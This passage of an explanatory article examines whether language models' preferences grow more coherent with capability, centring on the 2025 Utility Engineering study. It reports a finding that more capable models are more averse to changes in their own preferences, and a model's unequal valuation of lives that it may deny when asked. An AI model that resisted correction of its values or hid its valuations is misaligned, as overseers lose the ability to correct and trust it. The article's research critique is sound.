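# Does preference coherence in language models rise with general capability?

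## What is preference coherence, and why might it rise with capability?

Preference coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent ranking of its options. Economists and decision theorists developed the idea to describe people and firms. Researchers now apply it to large language models by asking a model to choose between many pairs of described outcomes and checking whether its choices are consistent with one another. Their interest stems from an older prediction in AI safety that artificial agents will have more coherent preferences as they grow more capable, and may eventually behave as if they had a single set of goals. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trend of this kind in language models, though researchers still disagree about how far it extends.

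### Preferences, rankings and utilities

Suppose a town has money for a library, a park or a swimming pool, and someone asks a model which it would prefer, two at a time. If the model picks the library over the park, the usual notation is library ≻ park. If it is indifferent between them, the notation is library ~ park. All these comparisons make up the model's preference relation.

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. If preferences are transitive, an agent that prefers the library to the park and the park to the pool also prefers the library to the pool. For a finite list of outcomes, an agent that meets both conditions has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, such as 3 to the library, 2 to the park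 and 1 to the pool. The numbers 100, 7 and 2 would work just as well, because so far only their order matters.

Three outcomes form three pairs, so asking a model to choose between the outcomes in each pair can produce eight patterns of answers if it never declares a tie. Six of these patterns are rankings. The other two are preference cycles, such as picking library over park, park over pool, and pool over library. An agent that tossed a fair coin for every answer would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

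When choices involve risk, the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. An agent with the expected utility property values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: U(L) = Σ p(o) × U(o). If a model with this property assigns utilities of 10 to the library, 4 to the park and 0 to the pool, a coin toss between the library and the pool has a utility of 5, so the model prefers it to the park for certain. If the park's utility were 7, the model would prefer the park, although the ranking of the three places would be the same. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's choices fit this formula exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, independence and continuity. Independence means that if x ≻ y, mixing each with the same third prospect at the same odds doesn't change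 the preference. Continuity means that if x ≻ y ≻ z, some gamble between x and z is better than getting y for certain, and another is worse.

Completeness is a real constraint on preferences, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains why by distinguishing indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who has no preference between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent if adding a dollar to either pot makes them prefer it. The same person may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may well not change that. This is a preferential gap, and an agent with even one has incomplete preferences. A forced choice, in which the model must name one of two options, cannot by itself distinguish a gap from indifference.

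### Four things that "coherent" can mean

The most modest claim is that a model's choices in one questionnaire fit one ranking. Even a program that always picks whichever option comes earlier in the alphabet meets this standard. It chooses the library over the park and the park over the swimming pool, its choices never form a cycle, and a utility function fits them perfectly.

The program's ranking can change when someone rewords the question. If the question calls the library a reading room, the program ranks it below the park. A stronger claim is that the ranking stays the same when the wording changes. Most decision theorists treat this as an obvious requirement of rationality. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), a commentary in a debate about framing, traces the requirement to the assumption that rational preferences are complete, and argues that without this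 assumption an agent can respond to framing and still be rational.

Coherence can also mean that a ranking extends to new or altered options, which a ranking may fail to do even if it holds under every wording of the original list. A model that prefers the park to the pool should presumably also prefer a park with better benches to that same pool, and it should be able to rank a skating rink that was never on the list. In the most demanding sense, coherence means that the model acts on its ranking. One test is to put the model in charge of the town's budget, without mentioning rankings, and check whether it funds the library.

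Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the next. This matters because the prediction about advanced AI is mostly about how it acts across many tasks, while questionnaires are by far the easiest test to run.

### The argument from exploitation

The best-known reason to expect coherence from capable systems is that incoherence wastes resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Omohundro's lecture on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person drives in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere better by their own preferences.

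*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates the argument with money. In its example, an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The agent has a dollar and is about to receive a slice of mushroom.

- It pays one cent to have pineapple instead, and has 99 cents.
- Someone offers onion in place of the pineapple, free of charge, and it accepts.
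- Someone offers mushroom in place of the onion, also free, and it accepts.

The agent has the slice it started with and one cent less. If it would pay a cent for every swap, each cycle of three swaps costs three cents, and after 33 cycles it has a slice of mushroom pizza and one cent left. Decision theorists call this a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because onion's utility would have to be higher than itself.

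Omohundro observed that rivals in a market or in nature exploit only the weaknesses they happen to find, whereas a self-improving machine could search its own design for every weakness and remove those that are easy to remove. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument without assuming that machines rewrite themselves. In this version, developers work to make systems competent, more competent systems displace the rest, and AI tools speed up both processes. If exploitable preferences make systems less competent, these pressures should reduce such preferences as capability rises.

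The pressure on language models to have coherent preferences is rather indirect. In training, they mainly predict text and earn reward on tasks, few of which resemble dealing with a trader who offers a circular series of pizza trades. If a preference cycle doesn't hurt performance in training, there is no obvious reason for it to go away. Bales notes in a footnote that, because optimisation happens in a training environment, the resulting system may approximate an expected utility maximiser mainly in situations like those of its training.

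The money-pump argument also depends on what the agent is assumed to care about. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger who flew out and came home. The passenger is back where they started with less money, but they are content because they wanted the trip. If whole histories count as outcomes, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so researchers can test coherence only if they fix the list of outcomes beforehand. Questionnaires do this, but a utility function fitted to the answers may not amount to a goal.

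### Does any theorem require complete preferences?

Writers on AI safety have often gone further, claiming that theorems prove an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't show that violating those conditions leads to losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

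A money pump does not directly establish completeness, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid it. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, leaving it worse off, but its preferences don't compel either swap. Thornley proposes that such an agent never take an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. The agent then keeps its gaps and is never money-pumped. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them.

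A commenter on Thornley's essay answered with a small theorem. The theorem concerns an agent that has a price for every switch between states of the world and can't lose money on any round trip. If the agent would pay to go from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Otherwise it would lose money on the round trip. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, because an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. The commenter agreed that completeness was an assumption, but thought the essay's title expressed this point poorly.

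*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives the more ambitious reply. It models an agent with incomplete preferences as two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. The pair therefore refuses to switch from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. They will receive only a few random offers of new toppings. Before the offers start, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto with some probability. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni where they would have been stuck with mushroom. Both gain, so an agent with this kind of gap has a reason to commit itself to a more complete set of preferences. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as intuitive, not rigorous.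 It assumes, among other things, that the two people agree about which offers are likely.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, denies that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. He proposes a rule under which an agent considers the whole plans it now finds acceptable and chooses any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proves that an agent which reasons backwards with this rule avoids sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty. Encountering options the agent had never conceived of may close some of the gaps in its preferences in practice, but he shows that some will always remain.

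An agent may have reason to adopt complete preferences, but no theorem shows that every agent that avoids waste must have them. The case against cyclic preferences is much stronger. The exploitation argument therefore gives better grounds to expect fewer cycles in more capable language models than to expect a firm preference between every two outcomes.

Even the argument against cyclic preferences has limits. Bales notes that company boards face fierce competition yet still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every member has a consistent ranking. Immunity to exploitation takes computation and effort that could be better spent elsewhere, and it has no benefit when no exploiter is around. Bales concludes only that the pressure moves advanced systems some way towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet, and experiments can test for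 such a tendency.

### Goals that carry over, and the opposite prediction

Another argument for coherence applies even when no one is trying to exploit the system. Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing machine whose owners also want it to play checkers. Before each action it has to decide which game to play, so it needs a common measure of what each is worth. The same is true of any system that works in many domains and has to divide time or money between them. If it had only unrelated habits for each domain, it would have no basis for choosing between them. The argument seems weaker for a language model that follows instructions, since the user can supply the priorities each time. It gets stronger as people give models longer tasks and leave more of the trade-offs to them.

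The opposing "hot mess" hypothesis is that systems become less coherent as they become more intelligent, perhaps because understanding the world in more detail gives them more specific preferences, which can conflict in more ways.

### What counts as more capable

Researchers usually measure general capability by a model's scores on broad benchmarks. Many studies use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while others use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. Scale is a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in its network. Mazeika and colleagues plot coherence against MMLU scores and describe the result as a trend in both scale and capability. Scale and capability tend to rise together within one family of models, but across families, a recent small model can outscore an older one many times its size. Developers also often don't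 disclose the parameter counts of their commercial models.

Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers, also complicates the comparison. Turning it on can raise a model's benchmark score without changing its parameters, and gives the model a chance to notice that an answer conflicts with its other commitments. If the high scorers in a study reason before answering and the low scorers do not, a rise in coherence could come from the extra thinking, from the larger or better-trained network, or from both.

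Models also differ in how they were trained. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people or automatic graders approve of. It usually also gives the model a persona, the character it plays by default. A helpful assistant with settled views is a fairly consistent character, so two models with the same benchmark score may differ in coherence because one has had more post-training. A model's consistent answers may also reflect its persona, and may not hold for every other character the same network can play.

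## What did the 2025 utility study measure, and what did it find?

Mazeika and colleagues released their study in February 2025, and NeurIPS published a revised version later that year. They gave the same long questionnaire to about two dozen chat models, fitted a utility function to each model's answers, and checked how well the function predicted the model's other answers. They then compared the results with the models' MMLU scores.

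### The questionnaire

The questionnaire draws on 500 short descriptions of events. Some happen to the model, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others happen to the world, such as global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid causing devastation. Some are chores, such as spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics, and a few concern AI, such as a group of AIs becoming citizens of Japan. This variety makes the test harder, because a model could easily rank sums of money consistently without having consistent preferences between money and the discovery of a new species in the Amazon.

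Each question begins, "The following two options describe observations about the state of the world ..." Two of these outcomes follow, labelled Option A and Option B, and then an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B". The model therefore can't declare a tie, explain itself or reason in writing before it answers.

The text "You receive a kayak" leaves most of the implied world unspecified, and two models may fill in the rest differently. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation in the NeurIPS version. For example, a model that treats cancer as already cured may assign little utility to news of a cure. They report little distortion in practice, but utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable.

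Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers asked every question twenty times, ten with one outcome listed first and ten with the other first. They used the share of answers favouring an outcome as their estimate of the probability that the model prefers it. If a model always picked whichever outcome was listed first, each outcome got half the answers, and the researchers treated the model as indifferent.

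Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Because each pair would be asked about twenty times, the researchers used only 8,965 of them, about 7%, and chose most of these as they went along. They first estimated the utilities from random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice. They then added pairs in batches of 500, updating the estimates after each batch. For each batch, they favoured outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had so far appeared in few comparisons. They favoured similar utilities because comparing two very different outcomes, such as less poverty and an asteroid strike, reveals little about the exact utility of either.

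### From answers to utilities

An ordinary utility function can't describe a model that picks the kayak 15 times out of 20. The researchers instead used a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from Louis Thurstone, a psychologist who proposed it in the 1920s to describe human judgments. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities in place of a single number. The curve for outcome x has a mean, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which measures how much the utility varies from one answer to the next. In each comparison, the language model acts as if it drew one utility from each curve and chose the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it chooses x over y is then:

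P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, that lies below z. If the two means are equal, the formula gives Φ(0) = 0.5.

Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1.0 and a kayak 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The difference between the means is 0.8, and the square root of 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, so the language model should choose the horse with probability Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. That is roughly 16 of the 20 answers. If each variance were 2, the square root would be 2 and the probability would drop to Φ(0.4), or about 0.66.

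If we add a ceramic mug with a mean of −0.6 and a variance of 0.5, the kayak should beat it with probability 0.79 and the horse should beat it with probability Φ(1.6), about 0.95. But the language model might usually choose the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the mug, and the mug over the horse. No set of means can fit all three results, because the outcome with the higher mean is always predicted to be the more likely choice. Every preference cycle therefore produces at least one wrong prediction.

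The fitted function has 1,000 adjustable numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, so it could match some of the noise in the answers. To guard against this, the researchers tested the function on randomly chosen pairs that they had left out of the fitting. Held-out accuracy is the percentage of these pairs in which the outcome the language model chose more often also had the higher fitted utility.

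This measure is lenient because a language model that picks the horse 11 times out of 20 counts the same as one that picks it every time, and because many random pairs are easy to predict, such as the asteroid against almost anything. Even so, a model can't score well by guessing. The researchers simulated a respondent that answers every question by tossing a coin, and its held-out accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship chat model in 2024.

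### The models

The main text lists 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. However, an appendix lists 28 open models as those used in most experiments, so it is unclear how many models each result covers. The open models come mainly from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, and range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. All had been post-trained and none used a reasoning mode, so the study has no data on base models or on the effect of thinking before answering.

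MMLU scores correlate only loosely with model size in this sample. Llama 2 13B ranks below Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU, despite having almost nine times as many parameters.

### More decisive, with fewer cycles and a better fit

The table gives the correlation between MMLU score and each of the main measures. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

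| Measure | Direction that indicates coherence | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence of choices | Higher | 0.873 |
| Probability of a preference cycle (logarithm) | Lower | −0.787 |
| Held-out accuracy of the fitted utilities | Higher | 0.756 |
| Error on lotteries with stated probabilities | Lower | −0.874 |
| Error on lotteries with implicit probabilities | Lower | −0.676 |
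| Error in valuing means by their ends | Lower | −0.556 |
| Free-text answers that name the top-utility option | Higher | 0.873 |

All seven correlations suggest that more capable models are more coherent. They are reported to three decimal places but are less precise than that. With 23 models, a correlation of 0.756 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 if the models are treated as independent. Many are closely related, including seven sizes of Qwen2.5, so the real uncertainty is greater. A positive trend is still by far the most likely interpretation.

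The first measure, average confidence, is the share of the twenty answers that go to the more popular outcome in a pair, averaged over all pairs. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o. The coin-tossing respondent scored 58.7%, which is roughly the practical minimum. It is above 50% because twenty tosses rarely split exactly ten to ten. The researchers interpret rising confidence as preferences becoming more complete. This seems doubtful, because indifference lowers a model's average confidence without making its preferences less complete. The trend shows that more capable models are more decisive, which is a separate property from completeness.

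The evidence on cycles bears more directly on coherence. The researchers took random sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely each model's preferences were to form a cycle. According to the text, this probability falls below 1% in the largest models. But the value they give for GPT-4o is a logarithm of −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the base is 10, as it is on their plot. Some other large model may have done better, although the plot's scale only goes down to 1%. Whichever figure is right, the largest models produce far fewer cycles than the coin-tossing respondent, whose probability is about 33% by the same conversion.

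Held-out accuracy also rises with MMLU score. The plot's accuracy scale starts at 65%, so even the weakest models seem to have had some order in their choices. The rankings improve from rough in those models to fairly reliable in GPT-4o.

### Utilities inside the network

The researchers also looked for the utilities in the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of a model's network produces as it reads text. They gave the models one outcome at a time, without asking for a choice, and trained linear probes to estimate the outcome's mean utility and variance from the activations. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers then tested whether the estimates predicted the model's choices between outcomes.

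Mazeika and colleagues compared three Llama models in this way. The best probe for the 1-billion-parameter model did little better than chance. Accuracy was higher for the 8-billion-parameter model and highest for the 70-billion-parameter model, where it approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the answers. They conclude that the larger models represent utilities internally.

Part of this trend is expected, since a probe can't reliably predict erratic choices. The result for the largest model is more informative, because it shows that the model's activations contain information about how it will rank an outcome before anyone asks it to compare that outcome with another. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it chooses. A model trained on a lot of text about what people welcome and dread probably encodes that too, and a probe for utility could be detecting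 it. To show that the model relies on this information, researchers would need to alter the relevant activations and see whether its choices changed to match.

### Gambles and delays

The Thurstonian utilities come from how consistently a model chooses one guaranteed outcome over another, while von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from choices between gambles. The two can disagree, so a check of whether the Thurstonian utilities have the expected utility property could fail.

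The researchers offered lotteries as options in forced-choice questions, fitted utilities to them from the answers, and compared each fitted utility with the lottery's expected utility. For example, if the fitted utility of $100 is 0.6 and that of $0 is −0.4, a lottery with a 50% chance of each should have a utility of 0.1. If its fitted utility were 0.5, the error would be 0.4. The average error shrinks as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −0.874, among the strongest in the study. It doesn't reach zero, though, as the scale on the plot starts at 0.3.

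Some of the lotteries, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, didn't state probabilities. An expected utility maximiser would value this outcome at the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to win. The error falls with MMLU score here too, though the correlation is weaker, at −0.676. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that models combine their preferences with their knowledge of the world. Examples like this one may have a simpler explanation. A Democrat winning and a particular Democrat winning are similar events, so a model might give them similar utilities without weighing any probabilities.

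Another of their tests complicates the link between capability and coherence. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various larger or smaller sums after a delay of up to five years, to measure how steeply each model discounts the future. They then compared the results with two standard curves. In exponential discounting, value falls by the same percentage every month. In hyperbolic discounting, it falls quickly at first and more slowly later, as it tends to in people. The hyperbolic curve's error fell as MMLU scores rose (correlation −0.576), while the exponential curve's error showed almost no trend (correlation 0.093).

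Mazeika and colleagues stress that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future. Economists also know it as a source of inconsistent choices. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months until it arrives. The agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, which is worth only about $955 to it. But if both payments are two years further off, they are worth about $294 and $300, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. Two years later it will reverse its choice, which an exponential discounter never does. On this measure, the more capable models look more like people but no more like the ideal agent of decision theory. The questions don't show whether a model would reverse its choice as time passed.

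### Means to an end

An agent with goals should value some things because of what they lead to. The researchers tested whether language models do this, using 20 scenarios. Each is a two-step Markov process, with two starting states, two final states, and fixed probabilities of moving from each starting state to each final one. In one scenario, Bob can work hard for a promotion or not. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

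If the promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth −1, then working hard is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not working hard is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. For each scenario, the researchers looked for the values of the final states that best explained a model's utilities for all four states. The remaining error falls as MMLU scores rise, but the correlation of −0.556 is the weakest in the table.

As a check, the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made a promotion less likely. The error was then much higher and no longer fell as MMLU scores rose. They regard this as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means. The result does show that the models' utilities fit realistic cause and effect better than a reversed version. However, a model that simply approves of hard work would produce the same pattern, even if it didn't value the work as a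 means to promotion. It would rank both hard work and promotion highly, which fits the realistic scenario but not the reversed one.

### Answers in free text

In all the tests so far, the model chose between "A" and "B". To see whether the same preferences appear elsewhere, the researchers asked questions that the model could answer in its own words, such as which painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum if it could save only one. Their utility maximization score is the percentage of answers that match the option with the highest utility. It exceeds 60% in the largest models.

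This is the study's best evidence that a ranking carries over from one kind of question to another. It's hard to judge how impressive 60% is, because the score for random answers depends on how many options each question has, and the researchers don't give that baseline. Knowledge could also explain some of the agreement. A model trained on many texts that call one painting the most important in the museum is likely to name it in free text and choose it in pairs. The questions are also hypothetical, so the model's replies are still stated preferences, although the researchers describe the questions as "real-world-style scenarios".

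A related experiment used training to change a model's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of US citizens, using census data for the profiles and a larger language model for the votes, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions to match the assembly's choices. On new questions, the model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its utility maximization score fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, which they interpret as a sign that the model still largely acts on its utilities. This would be stronger evidence if the training had changed which free-text answers ranked highest, but they don't report whether it did. The experiment does show that a modest amount of training can considerably change the ranking a questionnaire finds.

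The researchers also tested how models rate changes to their own preferences. They added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things reverses in the future, then refitted the utilities. More capable models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, with a correlation of −0.640 between MMLU score and the researchers' measure of willingness to change. This fits the old idea that an agent with coherent goals would want to protect them. The researchers add that the result doesn't show current models actively resisting changes, and Llama 3.1 8B could evidently still be retrained.

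### Different models, similar utilities

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, even across developers. They call this utility convergence, and they measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of utilities have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Coherence alone doesn't imply this similarity, because a perfectly coherent model could still rank outcomes quite differently from every other model.

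They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much utilities varied within the group. This variation has a correlation of −0.976 with MMLU score, stronger than any in the table, but the comparison is misleading because each point averages over five models and neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths away differences between individual models. The better fit alone would also produce some convergence, since two models that answer almost at random are unlikely to agree.

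Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because their developers pre-train them on much the same text. Similar post-training could have the same effect, as companies generally want their assistants to be helpful and inoffensive. Comparing base models with their chat versions could help separate these explanations.

The study also found that more capable models give lower ratings to outcomes that give them coercive power, with a correlation of −0.636 between capability and rating. Most models' preferences on 150 US policy proposals cluster closely, in line with earlier findings of a left-leaning bias.

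The researchers asked GPT-4o about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities. They estimated that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This result drew wide public attention, partly because a model with such an exchange rate may deny valuing people differently when asked directly. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) has since compared how models value public figures, companies, countries, sports and Pokémon.

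### Values "in a meaningful sense"

Mazeika and colleagues conclude in the abstract that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". They kept this phrase when NeurIPS published the paper, but dropped the word "genuine" from "genuine internal utilities" in the conclusion. They also moved the exchange rates from the main text to an appendix, and added the coin-tossing comparison and a section on limitations. The main numbers stayed the same. In both versions, for instance, the correlation for implicit lotteries is −67.6% and the utility maximization score of the largest models is above 60%.

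The NeurIPS version also clarifies what "meaningful" means. Mazeika and colleagues claim to show that models have values "in a decision-theoretic sense", and explain in an appendix that a utility function can describe whatever values an agent holds. By this standard, even a program that picks options alphabetically has values. It would fail the lottery tests, however, because a gamble's alphabetical position does not depend on the value of its prizes. The evidence for anything more than consistent answers therefore comes from the lotteries, the free-text questions and the probes.

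Even with these tests, the results could also arise because more capable models know more about the world, and so are better at judging which of two events most people would welcome. If chat models answer by making this judgment, the more capable ones should be more decisive, produce fewer cycles and value gambles more sensibly. They should also agree more with one another, because they are all estimating the same thing. Mazeika and colleagues could reply that a model that reliably chooses this way has values, wherever it got them. That is reasonable under their definition, but it doesn't establish that the model will pursue those values when carrying out a task.

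In places, the 2025 utility study makes broad claims about models' values. A diagram at the start of the paper lists among the findings that AIs "are acquiring their own goals and values". *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, the Center for AI Safety newsletter issue that introduced the study to a general audience, likewise describes models as "optimizing for internally learned values". The experiments support the narrower claim that, among chat models released up to 2024, those with higher MMLU scores gave answers about hypothetical outcomes that fitted a single utility function more closely.

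## How much of the trend could come from the way coherence is scored?

Two models that rank outcomes identically can get different coherence scores if one more often gives answers that contradict its own ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found firmer choices, fewer cycles and a closer fit in models with higher MMLU scores. All three patterns would also appear if every model had the same ranking and the more capable ones reported it more reliably.

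### Slips and cycles

Suppose a model ranks the library above the park and the park above the pool, and each of its answers agrees with this ranking with probability p, independently of the others. It can produce a cycle in two ways. It can answer correctly on library–park and park–pool but slip on library–pool, which has probability p²(1 − p). Or it can slip on the first two pairs and answer correctly on the third, which has probability p(1 − p)². The total is:

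p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

This is 25% when p is 0.5, 9% when p is 0.9 and about 1% when p is 0.99. The ranking never changes, so a fall in cycles is not enough to show that preferences have become more unified. (The simulated coin-tosser in the 2025 study scored about 33%, not 25%, which suggests that the researchers' calculation differs somewhat from this simple count.)

The formula assumes that slips are equally likely in every pair. In practice they are concentrated in pairs of similarly valued options, where they cause fewer cycles. The probabilities in the earlier example of the horse, the kayak and the mug (79%, 79% and 95%) give a cycle about 7% of the time. If each pair instead had the average of those probabilities, the rate would be 13%. If the horse and the kayak tie but both always beat an asteroid impact, no cycle is possible.

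GPT-4o seems to follow this pattern. Its average confidence was 90.3%. If its slips were spread evenly, about 9% of triads would contain cycles, but its reported rate converts to about 2.5%. The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers deliberately asked about many close pairs. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o's choices vary mostly between outcomes of similar value, as they would if it had a real ranking. The comparison doesn't show whether the weaker models lack such a ranking or have one that their answers reflect poorly.

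Counting cycles also gives some errors far more weight than others. In a ranking of 500 outcomes, reversing the answer for two neighbours only swaps their places and creates no cycles, while reversing it for the top and bottom outcomes creates 498 cycles of three, one for each outcome in between. A model that stops making gross errors, such as choosing the asteroid over the kayak, can therefore cut its cycle rate sharply without becoming surer about close choices, such as the one between the kayak and the horse. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, complained that the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting in triads only by its simplicity and convenience.

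Noise affects held-out accuracy too. A commenter who reran some of the experiments noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000, although models usually order such sums correctly when asked directly. The paper's first author replied that neighbouring values sometimes swap places in noisy data, and that asking about every pair often puts all the sums in order. Some of the apparent incoherence therefore comes from asking about only 7% of the pairs, and this probably hurts the noisiest models most.

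Another commenter proposed that models represent the preferences of an assistant character from the start, and that the questionnaire works better on larger models. Someone objected that probes of the models' activations also improve with size, so the change isn't confined to the answers. But larger networks offer more possible probes, which could explain that improvement. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that probes for utility improve faster than probes for other things.

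Answers can also vary without any slips. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that variable choices are not irrational in themselves, and that researchers need a standard for how lopsided choices must be to count as a preference. One standard, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least half the time. The mixture model instead allows an agent to answer from different rankings on different occasions, as long as each ranking is transitive.

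A model's majority choices can form a cycle even if each answer follows a transitive ranking. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from each of three rankings: library > park > pool, park > pool > library, and pool > library > park. The library then beats the park two times in three, the park beats the pool two times in three, and the pool beats the library two times in three. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that models do have several rankings. If a model settled on one of them, its preferences would become more unified and its cycle rate would fall. The cycle rate would also fall if the model just made fewer slips.

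### What happens to a model that always answers "A"?

Position bias can also lower the scores of a model whose answers aren't random. Because the researchers average over both orders, a model that always answers "A" gets a 50–50 split on every pair. Its average confidence is exactly 50%, below the 58.7% for a model that answers by coin toss. If the splits are treated as probabilities, a quarter of its triads are cyclic.

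Mazeika and colleagues report that the order of the options affects larger models' choices less often. That decline alone would make choices look firmer and preference cycles less common. After a social media thread showed that the order of the options sometimes mattered more than their content, the researchers added an appendix arguing that order effects are a learned way of expressing indifference. On their account, a model with no preference still has to answer, so it consistently picks one letter.

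They give three kinds of evidence. In a sample of pairs on which the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first, but it always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices, across a wide range of models.

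The car example shows that GPT-4o can read the question and respond to the amounts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also finds that position bias is concentrated where two options have similar utilities. But a weak preference would look the same as indifference. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) describes position bias as a bonus added to the score of whichever option is in the favoured place. Suppose GPT-4o gives the car a utility of 1.0 and $3,000 a utility of 0.8, and the label "A" adds 0.5. The car wins by 1.5 to 0.8 when it is option A, and the money wins by 1.3 to 1.0 when the money is option A. The model therefore always answers "A", although it prefers the car. If $10,000 is worth 2.0 and $1,000 is worth 0.2, the model chooses $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in either order, as the researchers observed.

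The improvement in held-out fit doesn't rule out a failure to process the question, either. A model might understand half the pairs and answer "A" to the rest without taking in the options. If the researchers asked each question in only one order, they would record a firm preference for whichever outcome they listed first. No utility function could predict these preferences, and they would distort the utilities of everything else. Averaging over both orders turns them into ties, which improves the fit. The fit would improve just as much if the model understood every pair and answered "A" to half of them because it was indifferent. The improvement shows that these "A" answers carry little information about the model's ranking, whatever their cause.

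Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found cases that look much more like failure. They gave nine models 18 Korean-language dilemmas between competing values and posed each dilemma 40 times, 20 with the options in each order. They call a model position-locked on a dilemma if its most common answer is the same letter in both orders. An indifferent model would meet this definition by chance about 34% of the time.

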